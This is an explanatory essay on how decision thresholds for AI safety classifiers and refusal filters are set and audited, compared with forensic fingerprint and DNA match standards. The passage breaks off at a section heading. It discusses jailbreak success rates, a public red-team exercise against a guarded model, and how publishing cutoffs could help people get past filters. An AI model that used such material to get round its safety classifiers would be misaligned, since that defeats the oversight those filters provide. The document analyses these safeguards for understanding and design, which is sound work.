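# Who sets and audits the decision thresholds of AI safety classifiers and refusal filters

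## What a decision threshold is and what it trades off

A decision threshold is the score, or level of evidence, at which a system or person acts. Fraud software declines a card payment above a certain level of suspicion, and a fingerprint examiner declares a match above a certain level of similarity. Companies that offer AI models to the public run classifiers alongside them. A classifier is a program that scores how likely an input is to belong to some class, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. When the score reaches the threshold, the system blocks the request. A classifier used this way is called a refusal filter.

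Somebody has to set the threshold, and that choice determines which dangerous requests get through and which harmless users the system turns away. Forensic laboratories have argued for about a century over who should set such thresholds, by what rule, and who should check them, while AI developers have faced the question for only a few years.

### From a request to a score to an action

Many refusal filters are language models trained to answer with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the filter can use that probability as its score. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a filter adapted to local language use, uses the probability of the verdict's first token. Another design, the linear probe, needs no second model. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers that the protected model produces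 internally as it reads and writes, then converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe of this kind at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The probe updates its score as the answer appears, and averages over recent tokens so that one odd word does not stop a harmless conversation.

A decision threshold turns a classifier's score into an action. The filter in *FlexGuard* (2026) rates risk from 0 to 100 and comes with suggested cutoffs of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A request that scores 45 fails under the strict and moderate cutoffs but passes under the loose one.

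Changing the threshold has almost no effect on some filters' decisions. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a filter that generates written reasoning before classifying content. It found that 99.8% of the filter's scores were zero or one, so cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7 would give practically the same decisions. At a limit of 1% false alarms, the filter kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

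The action can be something other than a refusal. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and its successors. It passes most flagged requests to a less capable model, an arrangement it calls a fallback. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a flag from the probe only sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier with its own threshold.

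### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless request that the system blocks. A false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Two rates describe how a filter performs at a given cutoff:

- True positive rate = harmful requests that the system blocks ÷ all harmful requests
- False positive rate = harmless requests that the system blocks ÷ all harmless requests

The share of harmful requests that the filter misses is one minus the true positive rate. Lowering the cutoff raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first rate against the second at every possible cutoff. Choosing a cutoff means choosing one point on that curve, which *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls the "operating point".

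Small movements along the curve can matter a great deal. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) draws such a curve for fingerprint examiners, using a large accuracy study in which the researchers knew the true source of every print. In the model, the similarity that examiners perceive between prints from different sources averages zero, with a standard deviation of one. For prints from the same source, it averages 3.52, with a wider spread. The examiners in the study behaved as if they declared an identification when the perceived similarity exceeded 2.97. At that threshold, an identification was about 500 times as likely for a same-source pair as for a different-source pair. This ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly an identification supports the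 conclusion that the prints share a source.

If the examiner lowers the line to 2.75, the likelihood ratio falls to about 250. At 2, it is 38.7, because the examiner identifies 88% of the same-source pairs but also 2.2% of the different-source pairs. The ratio falls because the true positive rate was already high and can rise only a little, while the false positive rate starts near zero and increases many times over. Thompson shows that lowering the line reduces the ratio even with different numbers, as long as the two distributions are bell-shaped and the line is where they overlap.

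### How well a system tells cases apart, and where its line is

How good a filter is and how strict it is are separate properties, though people often speak of them as one. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, distinguishes an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, where the observer draws the line. His example is a phone vibrating in a pocket. Someone waiting for an important call reacts to the faintest twitch and checks the phone many times for nothing, while someone who hates interruptions reacts only to a strong buzz and misses calls. Both may be equally good at telling a real vibration from a false one. Albright points out that anyone who receives a single verdict may be unable to tell whether it came from a sharp observer with a demanding criterion or a poor observer with a loose one.

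Published comparisons of AI filters raise the same difficulty. *Safety-Flag* (2026) ran several filters on a common set of benchmarks and reported both kinds of error:

| Filter | Harmless items it flagged | Harmful items it missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

WildGuard made fewer errors of both kinds than Aegis, so it was better at distinguishing harmful from harmless items on this test, although a filter has an advantage on any benchmark that was part of its training data. WildGuard and Llama Guard are harder to compare because Llama Guard raised far fewer false alarms but missed about three times as many harmful items. That could reflect a difference in ability or only a different cutoff. Telling which would require the whole curve for each filter rather than one pair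 of numbers.

Developers often move the boundary and improve the classifier at the same time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and two months later announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should catch, carving out benign uses in detail, and then retrained it. This moved the boundary and also made the classifier better at subtle distinctions. A looser cutoff alone would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have caused more misses. The company checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement doesn't quantify misses before and after, so readers cannot work out how much of the 85% came from better discrimination.

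### The expected-cost rule

Given a curve, which point on it should a developer choose? The standard answer comes from decision theory, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave it a careful statement for classifiers. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the classifier can see. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the request then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the request was harmless. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

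(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and the system should block even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. Only the ratio between how bad the two errors are matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. The harm need not be measured in money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

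Data cannot determine that ratio. Test results can show how many more harmful requests a lower cutoff would catch and how many more harmless ones it would block, but not how many students' biology questions it is acceptable to block to avoid one chance of helping a poisoner. To that extent the threshold is a value judgment, even when a developer picks it by a formula that looks neutral.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two defensible thresholds for each of its classifiers. The first maximises the Youden index, which is the true positive rate plus the share of harmless requests correctly allowed. The index weights these two rates equally, so when dangerous requests are rare, a single miss counts far more than a single false alarm. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a miss counts about 100,000 times as much. The second threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that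 the filter misses none of them. One badly scored example can lower this threshold for everybody, and the guarantee covers only the examples in the collection.

Anthropic has been fairly open about its own weighting. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. For biology, it justified the many false positives by the potentially catastrophic harm from misuse. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, in Fable 5's first days, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker model. Under the expected-cost rule, even that could be defensible if C_FN were large enough, so arguments that mention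 only the size of the catastrophe deserve caution. If C_FN has no limit, the rule leads to blocking everything. Any developer that releases a model has therefore accepted some finite ratio between the two error costs, even if it hasn't stated one.

Developers can partly control how much a wrongly flagged request inconveniences the user. A fallback answer annoys a user less than a refusal does, and passing a request to a second classifier barely affects the user. This explains how the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system could escalate about 5.5% of traffic while the system as a whole refused 0.05%.

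It would help if engineers supplied the probability and someone accountable to the public decided how much each kind of error matters, but the two jobs overlap. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe with a formula that penalises confident false alarms severely, because a single flag cuts off the rest of an answer. This built a judgment about how much false alarms matter into the probe before anyone chose a cutoff.

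The rule also needs p to be a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A filter can rank requests correctly and still assign them the wrong probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that WildGuard and another filter, Qwen3Guard, were among the strongest at classification but gave less reliable confidence figures. When the ranking is sound but the numbers are too extreme, Elkan advises finding the cutoff by experiment. The usual procedure, described in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), is to test each candidate cutoff on cases with known answers, add up the misclassification costs, which someone still has to supply, and keep the cutoff with the lowest total.

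### A day's traffic

Suppose an AI service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 0.05% of the harmless ones. (The second figure matches the refusal rate just mentioned, though that was a share of all traffic and not a measured false positive rate.) Each day the filter blocks 95 dangerous requests, lets 5 through, and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about 1.9% of the requests it blocks are dangerous.

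The filter in this example is very good, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.0005, or 1,900, nearly four times that of a fingerprint identification in Thompson's model. Most of its blocks are still wrong because of the low base rate, which here is the share of all requests that are dangerous. The odds that a request is dangerous are about 1 to 100,000 before filtering, and multiplying them by 1,900 raises them only to about 1 to 53. For half the blocks to be correct at the same catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

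Now let dangerous requests become ten times as common, with the same filter and the same cutoff.

| | 100 dangerous requests a day | 1,000 dangerous requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 95 | 950 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 16% |

The filter's measured precision is now more than eight times as high, although nobody has improved the filter, and ten times as many dangerous requests get past it. Total blocks rise by only 17%, so a manager who watched only that figure could easily miss the increase in dangerous requests.

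In the first column, the average blocked request has a 1.9% chance of being dangerous. A request right at the cutoff has a lower chance, provided that higher scores mean greater danger. By the expected-cost rule, a developer who is content with this cutoff treats a miss as more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm. An outsider with good estimates of the error rates and the base rate could make the same inference about a real filter.

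A change in the base rate should move the cutoff even when the costs stay the same. Developers often train classifiers on data with a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the resulting probabilities. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a request a probability of 0.99. If one request in 100,000 in real traffic is harmful, the corrected probability is about 0.1%. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it is about 1%. When a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for the corrected probability is about 0.5%, so the system should allow the request in the first case and block it in the second. The formula assumes that harmful requests look the same as they did in training and only their frequency has changed, but people trying to get past a filter give it harmful requests that look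 different.

### Filters, trained refusals and capability thresholds

A refusal filter decides on every request, millions of times a day, and its operator can move the cutoff without changing the model. Developers also train models to refuse requests on their own. The two layers can differ considerably in strength. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a Claude model without classifiers blocked 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), while the system with classifiers blocked over 95%.

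A model trained to refuse ordinarily has no threshold to adjust. Its tendency to refuse is in its weights, so a developer who wants it to refuse more or less often has to retrain it and check the result. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes an exception, in which the model is trained to begin each refusal with a special marker. An operator can then set a threshold on the marker's probability, much as they would with a filter.

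A capability threshold applies to a whole model and is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or pause. The threshold Anthropic cited in 2025 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic wrote that models of its class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". Developers make this kind of decision about once per model. The expected-cost rule still applies, but a developer with a handful of models has too few past cases with known answers to measure error rates or draw a curve. The decision also affects where the filter's cutoff should be, because each missed request is more harmful when the model is more capable, and the rule then calls for a lower cutoff.

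### Fixed and discretionary standards

Any of these lines can be a fixed standard, a rule stated in advance, usually as a number, that leaves the person applying it no choice about where the line lies. The old English requirement of sixteen matching points for a fingerprint identification was one, and a filter cutoff of 40 out of 100 is another. A discretionary standard lets an expert or official decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Albright describes how American firearms examiners may declare a common origin when two toolmarks are in "sufficient agreement", which each examiner judges from experience. Thompson writes of fingerprint examiners in general that the decision takes place entirely in the examiner's mind, with no recorded measurements and no objective rule.

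In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that combines numerical scores with reviewers' judgment. Four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

Fixing a number still involves discretion, because someone has to choose it, and it may fix less than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' cutoffs so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This fixes the refusal rate on one sample but lets the cutoff differ between classifiers. If a developer fixes the cutoff instead, the error rates can change when the underlying model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* counts a filter as damaged if such an update at least doubles or at least halves its false positive rate. Although both policies fix a number, they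 can lead to different decisions on the same request.

Forensic identification is a useful comparison because its practitioners have worked under both kinds of standard, with people's liberty at stake, and because researchers have tested examiners on cases with known answers. The comparison has limits. People who want to misuse a model probe its filter and adapt, whereas a fingerprint does not change in response to the examiner's rule. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025, 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, and four people did in the last two. Publishing a cutoff could make it easier to find a way past the filter, while publishing a fingerprint rule carries little of that risk. A laboratory can also ask a second examiner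 to review an identification before it reaches a court, but a service with 10 million requests a day has to let software make nearly all of its decisions. Finally, an examiner often compares prints from someone the police already have some reason to suspect, so the base rate is far higher than one in 100,000, and a match with a likelihood ratio of 500 is much more likely to be correct.

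## Fingerprints: from a fixed number of points to the examiner's judgment

The skin of a fingertip has raised lines called friction ridges. Examiners call the places where a ridge stops, forks in two or shrinks to a dot "points". A finger may have 75 to 175 of them, according to *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues*, a chapter of a report by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog. A latent print, the mark someone accidentally leaves at a crime scene, often shows only a small part of the finger, and shows it unclearly. The examiner compares it with an exemplar, a clean print from a known person, and looks for points of the same type, in the same positions, with the same number of ridges between them.

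A fingerprint examiner declares an identification when two prints agree in enough points. For decades, police in England and Wales set the threshold at sixteen points, but since 2001 they have left it to the examiner's judgment.

### How the number became sixteen

The Court of Appeal traced the history of the fingerprint standard in *Smith, R. v (Rev 1)* (2011), a murder appeal. Examiners had no set standard at first, though they accepted that twelve matching characteristics proved a match beyond all doubt. In 1924 the Metropolitan Police in London raised the number to sixteen, but some other forces declined to follow. Sixteen became the national standard in 1953. Mulhern (2006), the police officer then in charge of Scotland's new police services authority, gives the same date in *A new print job*. He says that the Home Office (the British interior ministry) wanted a common standard for court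 evidence. Scotland adopted the standard too.

In Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, Home Office minister Charles Clarke gave a different date for the requirement, 1935. He didn't say what happened that year, and neither the Court of Appeal nor Mulhern mentions it. The number probably spread in stages, from London in 1924 to the whole country in 1953, and 1935 may mark a step in between, but that is a guess.

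The reason for choosing sixteen is better documented than the date. According to the Court of Appeal, the aim in 1953 was a standard so high that nobody would try to challenge the evidence. A threshold could prevent courtroom challenges without anyone knowing how often two different fingers share twelve or sixteen points. Forensic Access, a commercial forensics firm, writes that experts concluded in the late 1990s that the figure had been "picked out of the air". The firm also describes a companion rule for marks from two fingers, which required ten points in each.

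A threshold this high reduces false positives, but it also keeps some correct identifications from reaching a jury. This troubled police most when a murder or rape case depended on a poor print. Participants at a 1983 conference agreed that an identification could be certain with fewer than sixteen points. They also agreed that a crucial print below the threshold might, on rare occasions, go to court, provided that only experts of long experience and high standing gave the evidence. Mulhern calls this the "dire and crucial" exception and says it applied only in serious cases.

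The exception is hard to defend under the expected-cost rule from the previous section. Missing a true identification does more harm when the crime is grave, but so does convicting the wrong person, so the ratio between the two harms may not change. The conference had also conceded that an identification could be certain with fewer than sixteen points, which removed the original justification for the number.

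The sixteen-point standard was never a rule of law either. The police had imposed it on themselves and could remove it. In the 1999 case of *R v Buckley*, the Court of Appeal held that a judge could admit fingerprint evidence with eight or more points of similarity, after considering the size and clarity of the print and any dissimilarities.

### The Evett and Williams review

The 1983 conference prompted the Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO) and the Home Office to order a review of the standard. Ian Evett and R. L. Williams carried it out in 1988 and 1989, and a professional journal later published it as *Review of the Sixteen Points Fingerprint Standard in England and Wales* (Evett and Williams, 1996). Evett and Williams visited fingerprint bureaux in the United Kingdom and abroad, examined the statistics of identification and the history of the rule, and gave ten sets of comparisons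 to experts from many British and foreign bureaux.

Evett and Williams concluded that counting points makes no sense as a guarantee of quality. The Court of Appeal later summarised their finding as being that the numerical standard had no scientific, logical or statistical basis, but it left out that they did not recommend dropping the sixteen-point standard. They wrote that a national number would be unnecessary if people could be confident that every expert worked above a minimum level of competence. Much of their advice was about how to reach that point. They wanted training to encourage questions instead of "doctrinaire obedience to dogma", and they wanted junior examiners to have a voice in discussions that a few influential seniors had dominated.

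So the review supported the claim that a fingerprint service can do without a fixed number of points, provided it has first tested its experts. Whether England and Wales tested theirs before dropping the number is a separate question.

### Replacing the number, 1994 to 2001

In 1994 ACPO decided that fingerprint evidence should rest on the expertise of fingerprint officers instead of a fixed number of matching points. Alun Michael, a Home Office minister, described the plan in Hansard (1998). He said that quality assurance, written standards, inspection and competency testing would support the change, which he called very much in line with the review. The MP who had questioned him understood the review's conclusions to cover training, certification tests, performance tests, file audits and blind trials of examiners and bureaux. Michael answered in general terms and did not report progress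 on each. He also said that the Home Office had commissioned no further studies.

The police planned to switch on 3 April 2000 but missed that date. In November 2000 Clarke told Parliament that ACPO would make the change in the new year, once it was satisfied that the bureaux had inspection, training and testing in place. The change took effect on 11 June 2001, as Hansard records, seven years after the decision. The delay counts in ACPO's favour, since it suggests that the safeguards were more than a formality.

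The new arrangement mostly controls who can be an examiner, whereas the old rule controlled how much evidence an examiner needed. One officer makes the identification and two qualified experts check it. The government set out the training in Hansard (2002). A recruit takes a four-week foundation course, completes five modules over 12 to 18 months, and works for another year before a two-week advanced course. Recruits may then testify only with the approval of the head of the bureau and the chief constable, usually three years or more after starting.

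The government was reluctant to call the new standard a matter of judgment. Lord Lester, a member of the House of Lords, asked whether an examiner's conclusion was subjective. Lord Rooker replied for the government that examiners apply set criteria, which "are objective and can be tested and verified by other experts". He did not list the criteria, so "objective" can only have meant that other trained examiners would agree.

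They did not always agree, as the murder case that reached the Court of Appeal in 2011 showed. In the spring of 2007 Alan Gore, a Nottinghamshire fingerprint officer with more than 21 years' experience, examined a mark in blood on the victim's door handle and found too little detail for a meaningful comparison. In February 2008, after the police had charged the victim's neighbour, Gore looked again with a new scanning and printing machine and spent much of a week on the prints. This time he found twelve characteristics in common with the neighbour's left forefinger. Two colleagues confirmed the identification, and none of the three kept notes of the points they had relied on.

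A defence examiner saw only two clear characteristics in the same area. After the jury convicted, the defence hired two retired police experts, who disagreed with Gore even about which lines on the handle were ridges and which the furrows between them. The judges found "a real and substantial dispute" and said a jury could reasonably have accepted the retired experts' view that the print was not the neighbour's.

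Twelve points would have been too few under the old rule, unless the police had treated the murder as one of the exceptional cases. But a numerical rule would not have settled the argument, because the experts disagreed about the count, with one examiner finding twelve points and another finding two.

### Other countries, other numbers

Clarke told Parliament in 2000 that European minimums ranged from eight to sixteen characteristics and that Norway had none. A 2002 survey cited by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found the same range. A print with ten clear matching points could be enough to identify a suspect in one European country and fall six points short in another. If identifications became unsafe below sixteen points, countries using eight should have made errors that England avoided, but nobody had collected the data to check. Some minimums also allowed exceptions. Spain's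 national police, for instance, let an examiner attest to an identification with fewer points than usual in certain circumstances.

In the United States, the International Association for Identification, the leading professional body, rejected a required minimum number of points in 1973. The working group that wrote the standards used by the FBI said that an identification needs "agreement of sufficient friction ridge details in sequence". It required examiners to weigh the quantity and clarity of the detail, but did not otherwise define "sufficient". In 2004 the FBI Laboratory had no minimum, but a supervisor still had to approve any identification based on fewer than twelve points.

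The Inspector General described the arguments that examiners, scientists and lawyers had made on each side. Critics of discretion said that without objective criteria, nobody can be sure that two examiners will reach the same result, and there is no built-in margin of safety. They added that research on how often different ridge features occur was lacking, so examiners who give extra weight to a "rare" feature are relying on personal impressions. Critics of counting replied that the minimums were little more than educated guesses. They said a count treats sharp and blurred points alike, gives no extra credit for unusual features, and draws attention away from the ridges between the points.

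Each set of criticisms describes a way errors can occur, but not how often they do. Two well-documented errors, one under each kind of standard, show more clearly how they happen.

### Shirley McKie: a misidentification under the sixteen-point rule

The Open University's *Certainty and uncertainty in identifications by fingerprint matching* describes the case of Marion Ross, who was found murdered in her home in Kilmarnock, Scotland, in 1997. Examiners at the Scottish Criminal Record Office attributed a mark on the bathroom doorframe to Shirley McKie, a detective constable on the investigation, who said she had never been inside the house. They attributed another mark, on a tin in the home of a suspect, David Asbury, to Ross. Asbury could not explain the mark, and a court sentenced him to life imprisonment.

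After McKie repeated her denial under oath, the authorities charged her with perjury. Several experts from England and the United States concluded independently that the doorframe mark was not hers, and in May 1999 the jury acquitted her unanimously. Judges later freed Asbury because the fingerprint evidence against him was unreliable. In 2006 the Scottish government paid McKie £750,000 without admitting liability.

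A public inquiry under Sir Anthony Campbell reported in 2011 that the examiners had misidentified both marks. According to the Open University, the inquiry blamed human error and inadequate procedures, and found no police conspiracy. In a news report archived by News Sniffer, Campbell said that examiners were "ill-equipped to reason their conclusions" because they were used to treating those conclusions as certain and were seldom challenged.

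Both errors reached court under the sixteen-point rule, which Scotland still had in 1997 and kept until September 2006. The standard had been set high to discourage challenges, and Campbell's remark suggests that the lack of challenges had become a weakness. Examiners who rarely have to defend their conclusions get little practice in finding errors in them.

A third mark in the case, on a gift tag, shows another limit of counting points. The examiners attributed it to Asbury, and the chart reproduced by the Open University has sixteen labelled points, the number the rule required. The inquiry found two misidentifications, and this mark was not one of them, so the attribution may well be right. But a reader cannot tell from a chart that stops at the required number whether the examiner saw many more points and stopped counting, or saw thirteen at first and kept looking for three more.

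Mulhern denies that the McKie case either drove or blocked Scotland's move to a discretionary standard. He says the service waited until it had external quality audits, new training and annual competency tests by an outside body.

### Brandon Mayfield: fifteen points, five of them imaginary

On 11 March 2004 terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police recovered a fingerprint from a plastic bag linked to the attack and sent images to the FBI. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the FBI laboratory identified the print on 19 March as belonging to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Spanish police reported on 13 April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its result and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to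 an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day. The FBI withdrew the identification and apologised.

Because investigators eventually had the true source's prints, they could check the FBI's work point by point, which is rarely possible. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* compares the fifteen points that the examiner, Terry Green, had charted with Daoud's actual finger:

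| Green's fifteen matching points | Number |
|---|---|
| Real feature, type correctly identified | 3 |
| Real feature, wrong type (for example, a fork read as an ending) | 7 |
| No such feature on Daoud's finger | 5 |

The ten real features matched by chance. Mayfield's finger had details in roughly the same places as the latent print, with the same ridge counts between them. The Inspector General found no report in the literature of more than eight or nine such coincidences between different people's prints, even among prints that researchers had cropped to hide the differences.

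The other five came from what the Inspector General calls circular reasoning, in which Green used the apparent match to interpret the latent print and then treated that interpretation as evidence for the match. Before Green saw Mayfield's print, he marked seven points on the latent print for a computer search. After seeing it, he changed the type or position of five of the seven, each time to fit Mayfield's print more closely. Four of the five original readings later proved correct. He also began to find new points in blurred areas where, according to the Inspector General's experts, the latent print alone gave little or no reason to see any.

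Two of the Inspector General's consultants disagreed about whether a fixed number would have prevented the misidentification. Dusty Clark, an advocate of numerical standards, said that a twelve-point rule, properly applied, would have stopped it, because there were never twelve points in adequate agreement. John Vanderkolk, an advocate of discretion, thought the examiners had paid too much attention to accumulating points and too little to the ridges between them, where the differences lay. The Inspector General concluded that the examiners' errors would have produced the wrong result under either standard.

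The evidence favours the Inspector General. Clark's argument depends on the words "properly applied", and the improper step was the counting. The examiners believed they had fifteen points, three more than required by a common standard that the French criminologist Edmond Locard proposed in 1914. Fifteen also exceeded the FBI's own twelve-point threshold, so the identification needed no special approval from a supervisor. The Inspector General did not think this mattered, because the supervisor who would probably have given the approval reviewed the prints informally and agreed with Green.

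The Inspector General still considered the FBI's existing standard inadequate. Without a definition of "sufficient", an examiner is more likely to be swayed by a first impression or to leave too little margin in a close case. The recommendations included more objective criteria, a written record of the latent print's features before the comparison begins, and checks by a second examiner who does not know the first one's answer.

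### A search changes what a match is worth

Mayfield became a suspect because a computer searched FBI databases containing more than 470 million fingerprints and returned the closest candidates. Searching this way affects how much agreement an examiner should demand, whichever standard applies.

Suppose, for illustration, that one finger in 50 million would by chance resemble a given latent print closely enough to fool an expert. If detectives already have a suspect, the examiner compares ten fingers, and the chance that an innocent suspect has such a finger is one in five million. A search through 470 million fingers should turn up about nine of them, and the computer is designed to put those at the top of the list.

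Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about certified examiners, told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 erroneous identifications. All but one involved a candidate from a computer search. These figures are from his memory and don't include how many correct identifications the searches produced, but they are consistent with larger searches carrying a higher risk of error. Computer searches like these weren't possible when sixteen points became the national standard in 1953. The same number of points could give a comfortable margin when comparing a handful of suspects but a much smaller one when searching a database.

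### What examiners do when researchers know the answer

Single cases show how errors happen but not how often. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They chose difficult pairs, and searched the FBI database to find prints from different fingers that looked alike.

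The false positive rate was 0.1% among comparisons in which the examiner had judged the latent print good enough for an identification. The false negative rate was 7.5%, and 85% of examiners made at least one such wrong exclusion, saying that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. Cases in which the examiner declined to decide do not count as errors.

Part of the gap between the two rates comes from the rules examiners follow. They can exclude a person because of a single discrepancy but need "sufficient" agreement to identify someone. The debate about sixteen points concerned only the threshold for identification. The numerical rule did not specify how sure an examiner should be before clearing a suspect.

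Seven months later the researchers retested 72 of the examiners on 25 pairs each, without telling them that they had seen the pairs before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*). When they changed their minds, they mostly moved to "inconclusive", the answer for evidence too weak to decide. They repeated none of the four retested false positives, but 30% of the retested false negatives.

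Disagreement between examiners followed the same pattern. In the first test, examiners reached at least 90% agreement on whether a latent was good enough for an identification on only 66% of the latents. They reached that level of agreement on whether to call a same-source pair an identification or inconclusive for 73% of those pairs. Most of the disagreement was about whether there was enough information, and it was concentrated in particular pairs. Nearly all examiners agreed on some prints, while the same examiner might reach different decisions on others if shown them again.

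Ulery and colleagues mention a type of statistical model that describes this well. Each pair of prints has some strength of evidence, and each examiner has a personal threshold that nobody can observe directly. Examiners agree when the strength of evidence is far from everyone's threshold, but when it is close, small differences between examiners, or in one examiner from month to month, decide the outcome. Under a discretionary standard, the result for a suspect with a borderline print therefore depends partly on which examiner gets the case.

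The researchers could score identifications and exclusions as right or wrong, but they could not score the decision that the evidence was sufficient. Two prints may share a source even if a blurred image of one doesn't justify saying so. At best, the researchers could check whether other experts agreed that the evidence was sufficient. So even when every print in the test has a known source, there is no outside check on where a discretionary threshold ought to be.

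The researchers probably reduced errors by designing the test to keep out case details that might bias a decision, which real investigations often supply. The results probably also include errors that a working laboratory would catch, because no second examiner verified the answers. No two examiners made a false positive on the same pair, which suggests that an independent second look would catch most such errors. In the Mayfield case, however, three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all accepted the same wrong match. The later examiners knew that colleagues had already made the identification, and all four were looking at an unusually misleading pair of prints.

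### What a fixed number could protect

The sixteen-point rule protected against one kind of error, in which an examiner counts honestly, finds only nine or ten points and feels certain anyway. The rule kept that identification out of court however confident the examiner was, unless the case qualified for the exception. It also gave defence lawyers something more specific to dispute than an examiner's sense of sufficiency, because they could ask to see the sixteen points.

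The fixed number meant that some correct identifications could not be used. The first benefit Mulhern lists for the new standard is that courts can hear the evidence whenever an examiner establishes identity, but he gives no figure for how many cases that adds. Without that figure, and without error rates from before and after 2001, we can't tell whether abolishing the number made fingerprint evidence in England and Wales better or worse overall.

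The rule gave little protection when the person applying the threshold also produced the count. Green matched the print to Mayfield by raising the count, which a fixed threshold cannot prevent. Software computes the score in an AI refusal filter, so a fixed threshold constrains decisions more there than it did in a fingerprint bureau. The closest equivalent for fingerprints is to make examiners record the points in the latent print before they see any print to compare it with. This would have preserved Green's seven original readings, and it works equally well with a threshold of sixteen points, twelve points or no fixed threshold.

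## DNA and firearms: written match rules, and the cases left undecided

Fingerprint examiners counted the matching points themselves, which weakened any rule about how many they needed. DNA profiling, which reached American courts in the late 1980s, seemed to avoid this problem because a laboratory could measure its samples and write down how close the measurements had to be to count as a match. Firearms examiners, who compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases, have mostly relied on judgment. In both DNA and firearms work, much of the evidence is too weak to show clearly whether two samples match, and experts still disagree about how to handle it.

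### The DNA match window

Some stretches of human DNA repeat a short sequence, and the number of repeats varies between people, so the stretches differ in length. Early laboratories cut the DNA with an enzyme and drew the pieces through a gel with an electric current, which moves short pieces further than long ones. A radioactive probe then marked the pieces containing the repeats as dark bands on X-ray film. Each probe usually showed two bands per person, one for the DNA inherited from each parent, and laboratories typically used three or four probes.

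The position of a band gives the fragment's length in base pairs, the units that make up DNA. Two measurements of the same fragment rarely agree exactly, so a laboratory needs a match window, a stated tolerance for treating two lengths as the same. Thompson (1993), in *Lessons from the "DNA War"*, compared the windows in use at the time. Lifecodes, one of the two companies that introduced forensic DNA profiling, required two bands to differ by no more than 1.8%, though it sometimes made exceptions. The FBI drew a window of 2.5% on either side of each band and allowed a match if the two windows overlapped, so bands about 5% apart could match. For example, a band of 1,000 base pairs could match one of 1,040 under the FBI's rule, but Lifecodes' rule would reject the pair.

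### People v. Castro

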